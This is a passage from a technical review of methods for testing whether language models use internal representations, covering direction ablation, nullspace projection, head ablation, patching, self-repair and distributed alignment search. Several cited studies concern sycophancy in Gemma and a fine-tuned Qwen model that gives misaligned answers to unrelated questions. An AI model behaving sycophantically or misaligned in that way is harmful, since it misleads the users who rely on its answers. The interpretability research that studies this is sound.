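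The models' own performance told a less consistent story. On the bracket task, removing one direction cost close to a third of the accuracy. On parity and permutations it cost between 0 and 4.9%, which would normally suggest that these models did not use the parity or the arrangement that the probe had found. That can't be right, because parity and the arrangement were the very answers that the models had to give. In this respect the experiment works as a test of the method on a case where we know the answer, and single-direction ablation gets it wrong. (An appendix reports much larger drops from removing one direction on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. These are hard to square with the main figures, so the near-zero drops may depend on details of the set-up. The refit results don't depend on them.)

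Ablating a direction can also have no effect because the activations barely vary along it, so removing it removes almost nothing. Probe training can produce such a direction. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ before training a probe, then divide the probe's weights by σ to convert them back into a direction in the original space. The second division gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary, so the activations may hardly differ along the resulting direction. Jiang found this in Mamba-130M, a pretrained model fine-tuned on parity. The probe direction carried no more variance than a random one, and ablating it reduced performance by 0.02%. This result doesn't show whether the model uses parity. Jiang therefore declines to interpret a single-direction ablation unless the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

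### Erasing a whole subspace

If one direction is not enough, the natural next step is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W₀, to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of W₀, which is the set of vectors x with W₀x = 0. The classifier can no longer distinguish any two inputs.
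3. Train a new classifier W₁ on the projected activations, and project onto its nullspace too.
4. Continue until no new classifier does better than guessing.

Each new classifier is trained on data with no component along the earlier classifiers' directions, so its own directions are perpendicular to theirs. The successive projections therefore combine into a single one, h' = (I − UUᵀ)h, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions the classifiers found.

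Jiang then removed this subspace inside the running model and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same dimension. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy, (clean − ablated)/(clean − chance), which is 0 if accuracy is unchanged and 1 if the model is reduced to guessing. On parity and permutations, removing the subspace gave relative drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Random subspaces gave 0.039 at most. In two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity, the relative drops were 0.71 for Pythia-160M, a transformer, and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces.

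The random comparison is essential because removing many directions harms a model whatever they contain. On the bracket task in the small models, the procedure reached Jiang's limit of 100 directions out of 128 without bringing the probe down to chance. Erasing those directions caused a relative drop of 0.93 in the transformer, but erasing a random subspace of the same size caused a drop of 0.59. The contrast was much clearer with only 32 directions, where the drops were 0.83 and 0.04. Jiang also removed just the original probe's directions from the two pretrained models on parity. This did no more damage than removing the same number of random directions at 10 of Pythia's 12 layers and 22 of Mamba's 24.

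These results have several weaknesses. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reduced the probe to chance accuracy within the 256-direction limit. On parity, the remaining probe accuracy averaged 0.54 in Pythia and 0.64 in Mamba, against a chance level of 0.5. Jiang calls the drops a lower bound on the drop that complete erasure would cause, which is reasonable only if they come from losing parity and not something else. The results also vary widely between seeds, and Pythia's 0.71 has a standard deviation of 0.35 over four seeds.

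The procedure also removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to word vectors from which a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so they might use the information that remains.

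A possible example is one of Jiang's four small Mamba models trained on parity, where removing 23 directions lowered the probe's score to 0.514 without hurting the model's performance. The obvious explanation is that parity survived in a nonlinear form, but the probe may instead have missed something linear. The second explanation is possible because this was the last of the model's four layers, where little computation is left to decode a nonlinear form. With a single seed we can't tell which is right.

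The choice of layer to ablate also matters. Jiang removed the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models on the bracket task. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablation reduced performance most at layer 7. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where ablation reduced performance by 0.67%, compared with 46.3% at layer 19. A researcher who ablated Mamba only at the layer with the best probe would therefore have reported almost no effect. Because each ablation removes a single direction, these results measure how sensitive each layer is to losing that direction, not where the model needs the information.

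### What else the erasure removes

Jiang's combination of nullspace projection with a behavioural test comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). *Amnesic Probing* erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly, a high figure because the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Erasing coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb, required removing 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could find where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but erasing that property did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy.

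Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the erasure removed other properties correlated with the one they were targeting. They attached the true labels to the erased activations and retrained the final prediction step to see if performance recovered. It recovered for part of speech, but reached only 73.8% for grammatical role (such as subject or object). The test is lenient because retraining can make up for some losses unrelated to the labels, so the failure to recover is a fairly clear sign that erasing grammatical role also removed much other information.

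A later replication suggests that the problem was serious. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection computes the difference in means between each class and all the others, then removes those directions in one step. LEACE is a related projection that provably removes all linear information about the concept. For all three properties tested, each method reduced a probe's accuracy to near or below that of always guessing the most common class. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each intervention, compared with 94.12% before.

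| Property | Method | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
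| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing more than 760 directions leaves almost nothing and makes the comparison with random directions meaningless. With the other two methods, erasing each property did more damage than random removal, which is better evidence that BERT uses these properties. But the damage was far smaller than under INLP. Erasing grammatical role lowered performance by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP, so most of the drop under INLP presumably came from losing other information.

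In the example h = (c + n, n), the first round of INLP leaves (n + c/2, n + c/2), and the second removes (1, 1)/√2, so nothing remains. This removes n as well as c, which matters if the model uses n for another purpose. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), removes c but leaves n in the second coordinate. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that, on word vectors, one mean projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

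Parity has two values, so mean projection would need to remove only one direction, whereas Jiang removed 66 to 100 of 128 in most of the small models. Random subspaces control for the number of directions, but not for what other information the chosen directions carry. It would be useful to know whether mean projection, followed by the same refit check, gives equally large drops.

### Is a refitted probe the right test?

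Some researchers doubt that the test should involve retraining. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier critics of erasure methods asked whether a model could be fine-tuned to use the information that was left. But an ablation is meant to explain an existing model, whose later layers cannot adapt to the edited activation. Canby and colleagues therefore judge an intervention with validation probes that are trained on unedited activations and then kept fixed.

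They score each intervention on two measures. Completeness is how near the validation probe comes to the intended result, which for erasure is an equal probability for every value. For a concept with k values it is

1 − (k/(k − 1)) × δ,

where δ is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. If a probe for a two-valued concept still gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after erasure, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. Selectivity is how little the probe's output changes for a property that the intervention should leave alone. Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys", where the number of the subject determines the verb and the number of the nearer noun does not. No method scored well on both measures at every layer, and methods that erase a concept were much less reliable than methods that change it to another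 value.

Their argument is right about large drops. Suppose h = (y, y) and the later layers read only the first coordinate. The model then fails without that coordinate, even though the second still contains y. Jiang says that when a refitted probe recovers, a large drop can't establish that the model needed the target. That holds for the information y, but the *direction* can still be necessary to this particular model.

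For nulls, the refit check is the better test. A fixed validation probe that reads the first coordinate would report complete erasure while the later layers went on reading the second. The refitted probe would find the second copy and show that the null is uninformative about y. Combining the two tests gives four cases:

| | Performance falls more than under matched controls | Performance does not fall |
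|---|---|---|
| **A refitted probe still reads the concept** | The direction contributes to the behaviour. Whether the model needs the information remains open. | The model can do without the direction on these inputs, but may depend on the information. |
| **A refitted probe is at chance** | The model needs something in the removed subspace at that layer, either the concept or something removed with it. | The model does not need linearly readable information about the concept at that layer. |

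The bottom right is the strongest evidence against use, and Elazar and colleagues' result on phrase boundaries is an example, though it applies to only one layer. When they hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries at middle layers instead, accuracy fell somewhat. Information erased at one layer may also be recoverable at later ones. After they erased coarse part of speech at any of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal.

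### Ablating attention heads

Researchers also ablate components instead of directions, most often attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer that move information between token positions. These experiments have no probe to refit, but they can go wrong in other ways. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing implementation of head ablation on GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) and found that it did not ablate heads.

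In each layer, the model joins the outputs of the attention heads into one vector z and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, which mixes them. To remove one head, a researcher has to set its part of z to zero before the multiplication, but the audited code set a slice of the result to zero afterwards. Suppose two heads output one number each, z = (2, 1), and W_O has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the result is (3, 1). Removing the first head gives (1, −1). Setting the first coordinate of the result to zero gives (0, 1), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

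Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, where the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the wrong version had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two versions' top five heads did not overlap. The wrong results would not have looked odd on their own, since they also ranked some heads above others.

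The choice of outcome measure also mattered. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on simple addition. An ablation cannot lower a score of zero, so accuracy on addition would show no effect for any head. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

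When 144 heads are compared, the largest effects in any one sample are partly due to luck. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and measured them on another 100. On the new examples, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, so its probability fell by about a third. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029, and sets drawn from the same layers averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had an average effect as large as that of the chosen heads. Selection probably exaggerated the effect little here, since the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical in the two halves, but one can only know that after splitting the data.

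These heads clearly contribute to performance on the copying task, but it is much less clear that they are specific to copying. Ablating them also hurt addition. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139, and random sets of heads produced a difference at least that large often enough to give p = 0.078. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage could plausibly affect almost any task. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the heads did pass the specificity test. Huang also set the heads' outputs to zero rather than to their averages, so some of the effect may come from activations that the model does not normally produce.

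### A well-controlled positive result

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports one of the more convincing ablations of a single direction. Given requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as a message in the wrong tone, Llama 3.3 70B asked a clarifying question instead of answering on 42 of 100 prompts, which the paper calls derailing. Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into halves, computed the direction on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The direction was the difference in mean activations between derailed and other prompts, taken at layer 40 on the last token before the response.

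Ablating the direction at all 80 layers reduced derailing from 21 of 50 prompts to 9 in the first test half, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the second. In the first half, 14 prompts stopped derailing and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 prompts derailing, nearly the same as no ablation, although it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. The two non-random directions, computed from separate prompts, had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so neither is likely to be an accident of its sample.

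Adding the direction at layer 40 also raised derailing from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered derailing to 0%. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour on ordinary prompts. It does not show that the direction is necessary in general, since 9 and 5 prompts still derailed after the direction was ablated. Jalal-Kamali does not report refitting a probe, so we don't know whether those prompts derailed because of information that the ablation left behind or for some other reason.

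A random direction is a rather mild control for ablation, as it is for steering. In ablation, this is because it captures very little of the variance in the activations. Ablating the fitted direction changed the wording of every response, so it disturbed the model more than ablating a random one. A harder control would ablate directions that carry as much variance as the fitted one. Jiang ran such controls on the small models and they did almost no damage, but that may not hold for a 70-billion-parameter model writing free text.

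It is also somewhat unclear what the direction represents. A probe on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, predicted which prompts would derail the larger model with 72% balanced accuracy, compared with 87% for a probe on the larger model itself. Some of the signal is therefore probably the ambiguity of the prompt, which could well cause the model to ask for clarification but is different from a decision to ask.

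### The interventions that were tested

Any conclusion from an ablation is also limited to the kind of ablation performed. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit by writing the measured quantity as an average,

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution and Y is a score between 0 and 1. Changing either distribution changes θ, even if the model and the explanation stay the same. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, which kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped each kept unit's value between two images with probability p, and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's. They agreed 99.0% of the time when p was 0.1 and 68.9% when p was 0.5. Neither figure is the correct one in general.

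The effect of an ablation depends on which layers and positions are edited, which is why ablating Che and Li's refusal direction had a small effect at one layer and token but a large effect everywhere at once. If other components can compensate for the loss of either of two directions, ablating each one alone may show no effect even when ablating both together has a large one.

Asiaee's main contribution is to the statistics. If a researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average lies within

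√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of θ. For 50 prompts and 95% confidence that is 19 percentage points either way, which is a useful reminder of how little 50 prompts can establish about a rate. (Jalal-Kamali's comparison is stronger than this suggests, because the same prompts appear in every condition.) If the researcher looks at the results as they come in and stops when they seem clear, the formula no longer holds. The simplest correction that Asiaee gives widens the interval at 50 prompts to 35 points. A more refined method, which takes account of how much the scores actually vary, needs far less data. For a set of 13 heads in GPT-2 small, it established that patching restored at least 90% of the normal behaviour after 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for the simple correction.

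Choosing the best of K candidates requires a further adjustment, such as dividing δ by K, unless the researcher tests the choice on new data, as Huang did. These statistical methods cannot correct for an ablation that leaves the information in place. Asiaee says the method estimates the effect of a stated intervention but cannot establish whether the intervention isolates the right cause. With enough runs, Jiang could have measured the effect of removing one direction to any precision, but a refitted probe would still have been able to read parity.

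## Why can a component pass a patching test and fail an ablation test?

Suppose a researcher copies one component's output from a run on input A into a run on input B, and the model switches to A's answer. The researcher then removes the same component, and the model's answer to B stays the same. Both results can be correct, because patching and ablation change the component's output by different amounts.

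### What each intervention measures

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives these amounts for a simplified model. Several components, which Khemais calls carriers, each add a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. A linear readout turns the total into one number s, whose sign decides between two answers:

s(x) = b + Σᵢ βᵢαᵢ(x).

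Here αᵢ(x) is carrier i's coefficient on input x, and βᵢ is the readout's weight on that carrier's vector. The term b covers everything else, and we can treat it as constant across inputs.

Patching a carrier from A into B replaces βα(B) with βα(A), so the readout on B changes by β(α(A) − α(B)). Ablating the carrier on B replaces βα(B) with zero, so the readout changes by −βα(B). Patching therefore measures how much the carrier's contribution differs between A and B, while ablation measures how large it is on B.

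For example, two carriers might each have weight 1, a coefficient of +2 on A and a coefficient of −1 on B, with b = 0.

| Intervention | Readout on A | Readout on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −2 |
| Patch one carrier from the other input | +1 | +1 |
| Ablate one carrier | +2 | −1 |
| Ablate both carriers | 0 | 0 |

Patching one carrier from A into B flips B's answer, but ablating one carrier flips neither A's answer nor B's. Patching one carrier from B into A doesn't flip A's answer either, so a patching result can depend on the direction of the patch.

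A component can also fail a patching test and pass an ablation test, because the size of either effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If a component contributes −3 to the readout on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it raises B's readout from −2 to +1.

Khemais found the first kind of disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up a key in a list and return its value. A marker indicated whether the token was the key itself or a stand-in that the network had to translate back by a fixed rule. Patching the output of the first feed-forward block between the two formats changed the answer 85% of the time. When the weights feeding that output were ablated, the network was still correct on 57% of inputs in the format tested. This is a substantial loss, but much smaller than expected if the block were necessary.

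*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) repeats the comparison on a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Input B swaps the two names' roles. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais searched for up to six attention heads and feed-forward blocks that restore the answer when patched together. For Anna and Mike, patching six sites restored the answer completely, but zeroing the same six left 76% of the difference between the readouts on the two inputs. For the other four pairs, ablation left 17% to 40%. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often the two methods disagree this much.

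### Three explanations for a null ablation

When a component passes a patching test but ablating it changes no answers, other carriers may be supplying enough of the same signal. In the table, one remaining carrier contributes −1 on B, which is enough to keep the answer.

Later components may also change their outputs in a way that offsets the ablation. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, after ablating an attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B and finding that later layers compensated. Researchers also call it self-repair.

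An ablation can have no effect even without a second carrier or any repair. Suppose a single carrier has a coefficient of 3 on A and 0 on B. Adding b = −2 gives readouts of +1 on A and −2 on B. Patching the carrier from A into B changes B's readout to +1 and flips the answer. Ablating the carrier on B changes nothing, because its coefficient there is already 0.

Ablating the carrier on both inputs helps to separate these explanations. In the last example, ablating it on A gives −2 and flips the answer. More generally, if one carrier accounts for the whole difference between A and B and nothing compensates, removing it gives both inputs the same readout, so one of the answers must change. If neither changes and the simplified model holds, there must be other carriers or some compensation. Researchers can then repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original outputs. If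 the damage grows, those components were compensating.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small. Earlier work had identified three main heads in that model that help write the correct name in IOI, and eight backup heads. They measured the margin between the logits (raw scores) of the correct and competing names. Ablating the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so their response to the ablation offset some of the damage.

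### Does the model repair itself?

Khemais's analysis of a single transformer block shows that a fixed computation can produce the same observable behavior as a component that switches on when another fails. Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest that such a switch occurs.

The feed-forward block in a layer reads the residual stream after the attention heads have added their outputs to it. Suppose a head adds 2 and the feed-forward block always outputs minus half of what it reads. The total is 2 − 1 = 1. If we remove the head and assume the feed-forward output stays at −1, we predict a total of −1. But the feed-forward block now reads 0 and outputs 0, so the total is 0. Removing the head lowers the total by 1 instead of the predicted 2, even though the feed-forward block follows the same rule throughout.

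Khemais calls the gap between the prediction and the real network an interaction. If g is the combined effect of normalization and the feed-forward block, r is what it reads and η is the part the ablated head contributed, then removing the head alone gives an interaction of

Δ = g(r − η) − g(r) ≈ −Dg(r)η,

where Dg(r) is the matrix of derivatives of g at r. In the example this is −(−½) × 2 = +1. The error of the approximation shrinks with the square of η, but the interaction itself shrinks only in proportion to η, so it is not negligible just because the head's contribution is small. Ablating only the feed-forward block produces no interaction of this kind, since nothing it reads has changed.

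To test whether interactions matter in practice, Khemais ablated 39 sets of carriers across five small transformers and compared each edited network with the additive prediction. The prediction matched the network's answer less often when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 sets had also suggested a threshold, because the additive model described the network well when the interaction was below 6.78 logits and badly when it was above 9.95, and none of those sets fell in between.

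Khemais then applied that rule, unchanged, to all 39 sets. It failed on nine, including six of the 25 new ones, and seven sets fell inside the supposedly empty band. Three of the original 14 changed sides when Khemais remeasured them on new inputs. The correlation held on the new sets, at −0.85, so a large interaction is a good reason to distrust the additive arithmetic, but there is no known cut-off below which the arithmetic is safe.

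Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is generally of this fixed kind. They place every intervention on one scale. If a component has activation a on an input and a′ on a matched input with the opposite answer, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 − λ(a′ − a)/2.

At λ = +1 the component keeps its own value, at λ = 0 it takes the midpoint, and at λ = −1 it takes the other input's value, as in patching. Setting it to zero can correspond to any point on this scale. In the two-carrier example, zero ablation is equivalent to λ = +⅓ on B, which removes a third of the difference between the inputs, and to λ = −⅓ on A, which removes two thirds. A researcher who ablates to zero therefore intervenes with different strengths on different inputs, without having chosen those strengths.

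Ahmad and colleagues tested four chat models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the dose on these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict. Between λ = −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 directions and negative for 52 of those. These 52 are called counterweights, because their support for the correct verdict rises as the main neurons' signal falls. Several of them pushed against the correct verdict in the ordinary model. Lowering the main neurons' signal by ablation partly removes that opposition, which looks like added support. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well (R² of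 0.65 to 0.91), whereas a component that switched on at some level of damage should produce a bend.

The proportion of counterweights may not generalize, because the evidence covers one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

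This conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant, but their own measurements seem to fit the counterweight account better. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation and contributed more as more of the main heads were removed. Whether the backups are newly recruited or were active all along, ablating a single component can change behaviour much less than its direct contribution would suggest. But if they are a standing counterweight, they also affect ordinary inputs, and the model needs no means of detecting damage.

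### High sufficiency and low necessity in sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report one of the widest gaps between patching and ablation results. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations with social pressure to agree, using system prompts that described either a neutral persona or one of three sycophantic personas (warm, ingratiating or conflict-avoiding). For each sycophantic persona, they subtracted the neutral activation from the persona's activation in the same situation, then found the principal components of the differences.

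To test sufficiency, they took a persona's average difference, kept only the part within the first eight components and added it to neutral runs at layer 18. This recovered 0.98 of the persona's behavioural shift for the ingratiating persona, 0.86 for the warm one and 0.40 for the conflict-avoiding one. To test necessity, they removed 32 components at layer 22 from runs with the persona prompt and computed

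(KL_ablated − KL_random)/(KL_full − KL_random).

Each term is the KL divergence caused by one intervention: removing the persona's components, removing the same number of random directions, or setting the whole layer's output to zero. The scores were 0.063 for the warm persona, 0.008 for the ingratiating one and 0.012 for the conflict-avoiding one. Choosing the components a different way raised the ingratiating persona's score to 0.068, still below 0.07.

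Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly. That is plausible, but comparing the sufficiency score of 0.98 with the necessity score of 0.008 greatly exaggerates the evidence for it, because the scores have different denominators. Sufficiency is measured relative to the persona's effect, while necessity is measured relative to the damage from deleting the entire layer, which presumably disrupts far more than sycophancy. If the persona accounted for only 5% of that damage, removing it completely would give a necessity score of about 0.05.

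The ablation also covered only the last token at one layer, so later layers could still use the persona description in the rest of the prompt. As with Jiang's ablations, some of the information also remained at the ablated position. After Jain and colleagues removed ten components at layer 18, a new probe still identified every neutral prompt, though it could barely distinguish the three personas.

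The two high sufficiency scores also differ in reliability. The 0.98 has a standard deviation of 0.34, but the 0.86 has one of 2.30, so the warm persona's effect varied widely. A more informative ablation would remove the components at every layer and token and measure how much of the original behavioural shift disappears, which would put both tests on the same scale.

### Is steering the better test?

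Some researchers respond to redundancy by using steering instead of ablation. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered SAE features in Gemma-3-4B that distinguish the model's default Assistant character from role-played personas and story characters. They chose steering because a concept may be split across several features, so ablating one leaves the others, and because the model can recover the same information from other tokens. Adding a signal avoids both problems. They report that in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to, but they give no numbers.

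Steering is more sensitive than ablation when there is redundancy. In the two-carrier example, adding 3 to one carrier's coefficient flips B whatever the other carrier does. But adding 3 would also flip B if that carrier's coefficient were zero on every ordinary input, so steering can't show whether the model relies on the carrier.

For example, Danilov and colleagues steered each feature at every token, at twice its peak activation. Steering some features made the model drop a persona and talk as the Assistant, even though those features were not active mainly when the model was acting as the Assistant. One of them was active only when a user asked for a story.

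They also steered with 50 random directions per layer and applied the consistency test they had used for real features. In the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed, so a consistent change in the output is not enough evidence by itself. None of the random directions made the model behave like the Assistant, so that effect is still informative.

Ablating a single direction can also substantially change a model's behavior, so redundancy does not always hide the whole effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examines a Qwen2.5-32B model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, that also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Ablating the model's own "persona" direction over a band of layers reduced such answers from about 21% to about 10%, while a random ablation matched for its effect on coherence left them near 22%. The paper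 describes this result as showing necessity, although about half the misaligned answers remained.

When a narrow ablation has no effect, a broader one is often a better next step than steering. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* removes the capitulation direction at the input, middle and output of every block, so no layer can write it back. This removes copies along the same direction at other layers and tokens, but not copies along other directions or in other components.

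### Ablating components together

If two components can each support a behaviour, removing both should reveal it. For components 1 and 2, with separate effects δ₁ and δ₂ and a joint effect δ₁₂, the interaction is

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

Parallel carriers need not interact in this sense. In the table, removing either carrier alone raises B's readout by 1 and removing both raises it by 2, so I = 0. If b were +0.5 instead of zero, removing both would change B's answer, but removing either alone would not. Counting changed answers would then suggest an interaction even though the effects on the readout add, so it is better to measure the readout itself.

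In GPT-2 small, ablating the three main IOI heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. We would expect this excess if some heads matter more once others are gone.

Testing every combination takes a lot of compute, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Gong and colleagues instead start from a known set of main components. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with that set intact and then with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Single ablations cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because both have zero effect in the intact model. When the main components are removed, only the backup's effect grows.

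This ranking put a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the ranking was not just responding to damage, they also removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the main heads in depth, loss of performance and overall change in output. With those sets, the figure fell to 40%. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly finds that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed blocks computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

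The method performs less well outside this well-studied circuit. In 12 tests on other sets of heads and prompts, its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a good set of main components to start from.

Joint effects are easy to misread when the outcome is a KL divergence. Jain and colleagues ablated pairs of heads and called a pair redundant if the joint divergence was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. If two heads back each other up, we would expect it to be larger. But even a larger divergence wouldn't establish an interaction, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the output scores. When two heads' effects simply add, the joint divergence can range from almost zero, if the effects are opposite, to about twice the sum, if they are identical. Jain and colleagues'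 ratios of joint to summed divergence for individual pairs, from 0.16 to 1.74, all fall within that range, so they don't show whether any of these heads back each other up.

Removing more components can also reverse the effect on behaviour. In one of Khemais's small transformers, ablating a single head made the network treat 93% of ordinary keys as stand-ins. When the feed-forward block in the same layer was ablated too, the network answered 99.7% of ordinary keys correctly but treated 97.7% of stand-ins as ordinary keys. A researcher who had tested only the two together would have concluded that these components handle stand-ins, and would have missed that removing the head alone damages performance on ordinary keys.

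## Can an intervention work through a pathway the model does not normally use?

A patch can alter a model's answer through the kind of dormant pathway Lin and Liu mention, by changing a value that stays constant on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component.

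### A three-coordinate example

Patching along a direction v changes the output only if the activation's component along v differs between the two inputs and later computation responds to a change along v. A direction can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated parts. One part, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other, which they call dormant, could affect the output but has the same value on every ordinary input.

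Their example is a small network that returns its input. It turns x into the activation h = x(1, 0, 1) and outputs h·(0, 2, 1) = x. The first coordinate of h is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although its output weight is 2. The third carries x to the output.

Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x' into a run on x. The readings are x'/√2 and x/√2, so

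h' = (x, 0, x) + ((x' − x)/2)(1, 1, 0) = ((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2, x).

The output is 2(x' − x)/2 + x = x'. For x = 1 and x' = 5, the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, although the third coordinate still has its original value of 1. Patching the third coordinate alone gives (1, 0, 5) and also an output of 5, so the outputs don't distinguish the two patches. Patching either the first or the second coordinate alone does not change the output.

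### Why optimisation finds such directions

Nobody would be likely to choose (1, 1, 0)/√2 by hand, but a search for effective directions can find it. The usual search method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which produced the trained subspace that beat Steele and colleagues' hand-built steering. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows, including a variable such as "which name came first". DAS then learns a rotation R of the activation space. To patch a value from activation h̃ into activation h, it computes

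h' = Rᵀ[(I − D)Rh + DRh̃],

where the diagonal matrix D selects the first k rotated coordinates. The hypothesised algorithm gives the answer that should follow if the variable had the other input's value. Training adjusts R to make that answer more probable, while the model's weights stay frozen. Researchers score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test patches after which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

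This objective rewards the right output regardless of how the patch produces it. Suppose v = cos θ · d + sin θ · e, where d is a disconnected direction and e a dormant one. Patching along v moves the activation along e by cos θ sin θ times the difference between the two inputs' activations along d. This movement is zero if v equals d or e, and largest when v mixes them equally. Training therefore favours the mixture if the component contains no better direction.

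Feed-forward blocks have many directions that can form such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each block's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the block's output. Some of these vary with whatever information is in the residual stream. The output matrix also has full rank, so every direction in the residual stream has some hidden direction that can write to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect effective mixtures in most blocks that lie between two components exchanging a signal, even if those blocks take no part in the exchange.

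### The indirect-object experiment

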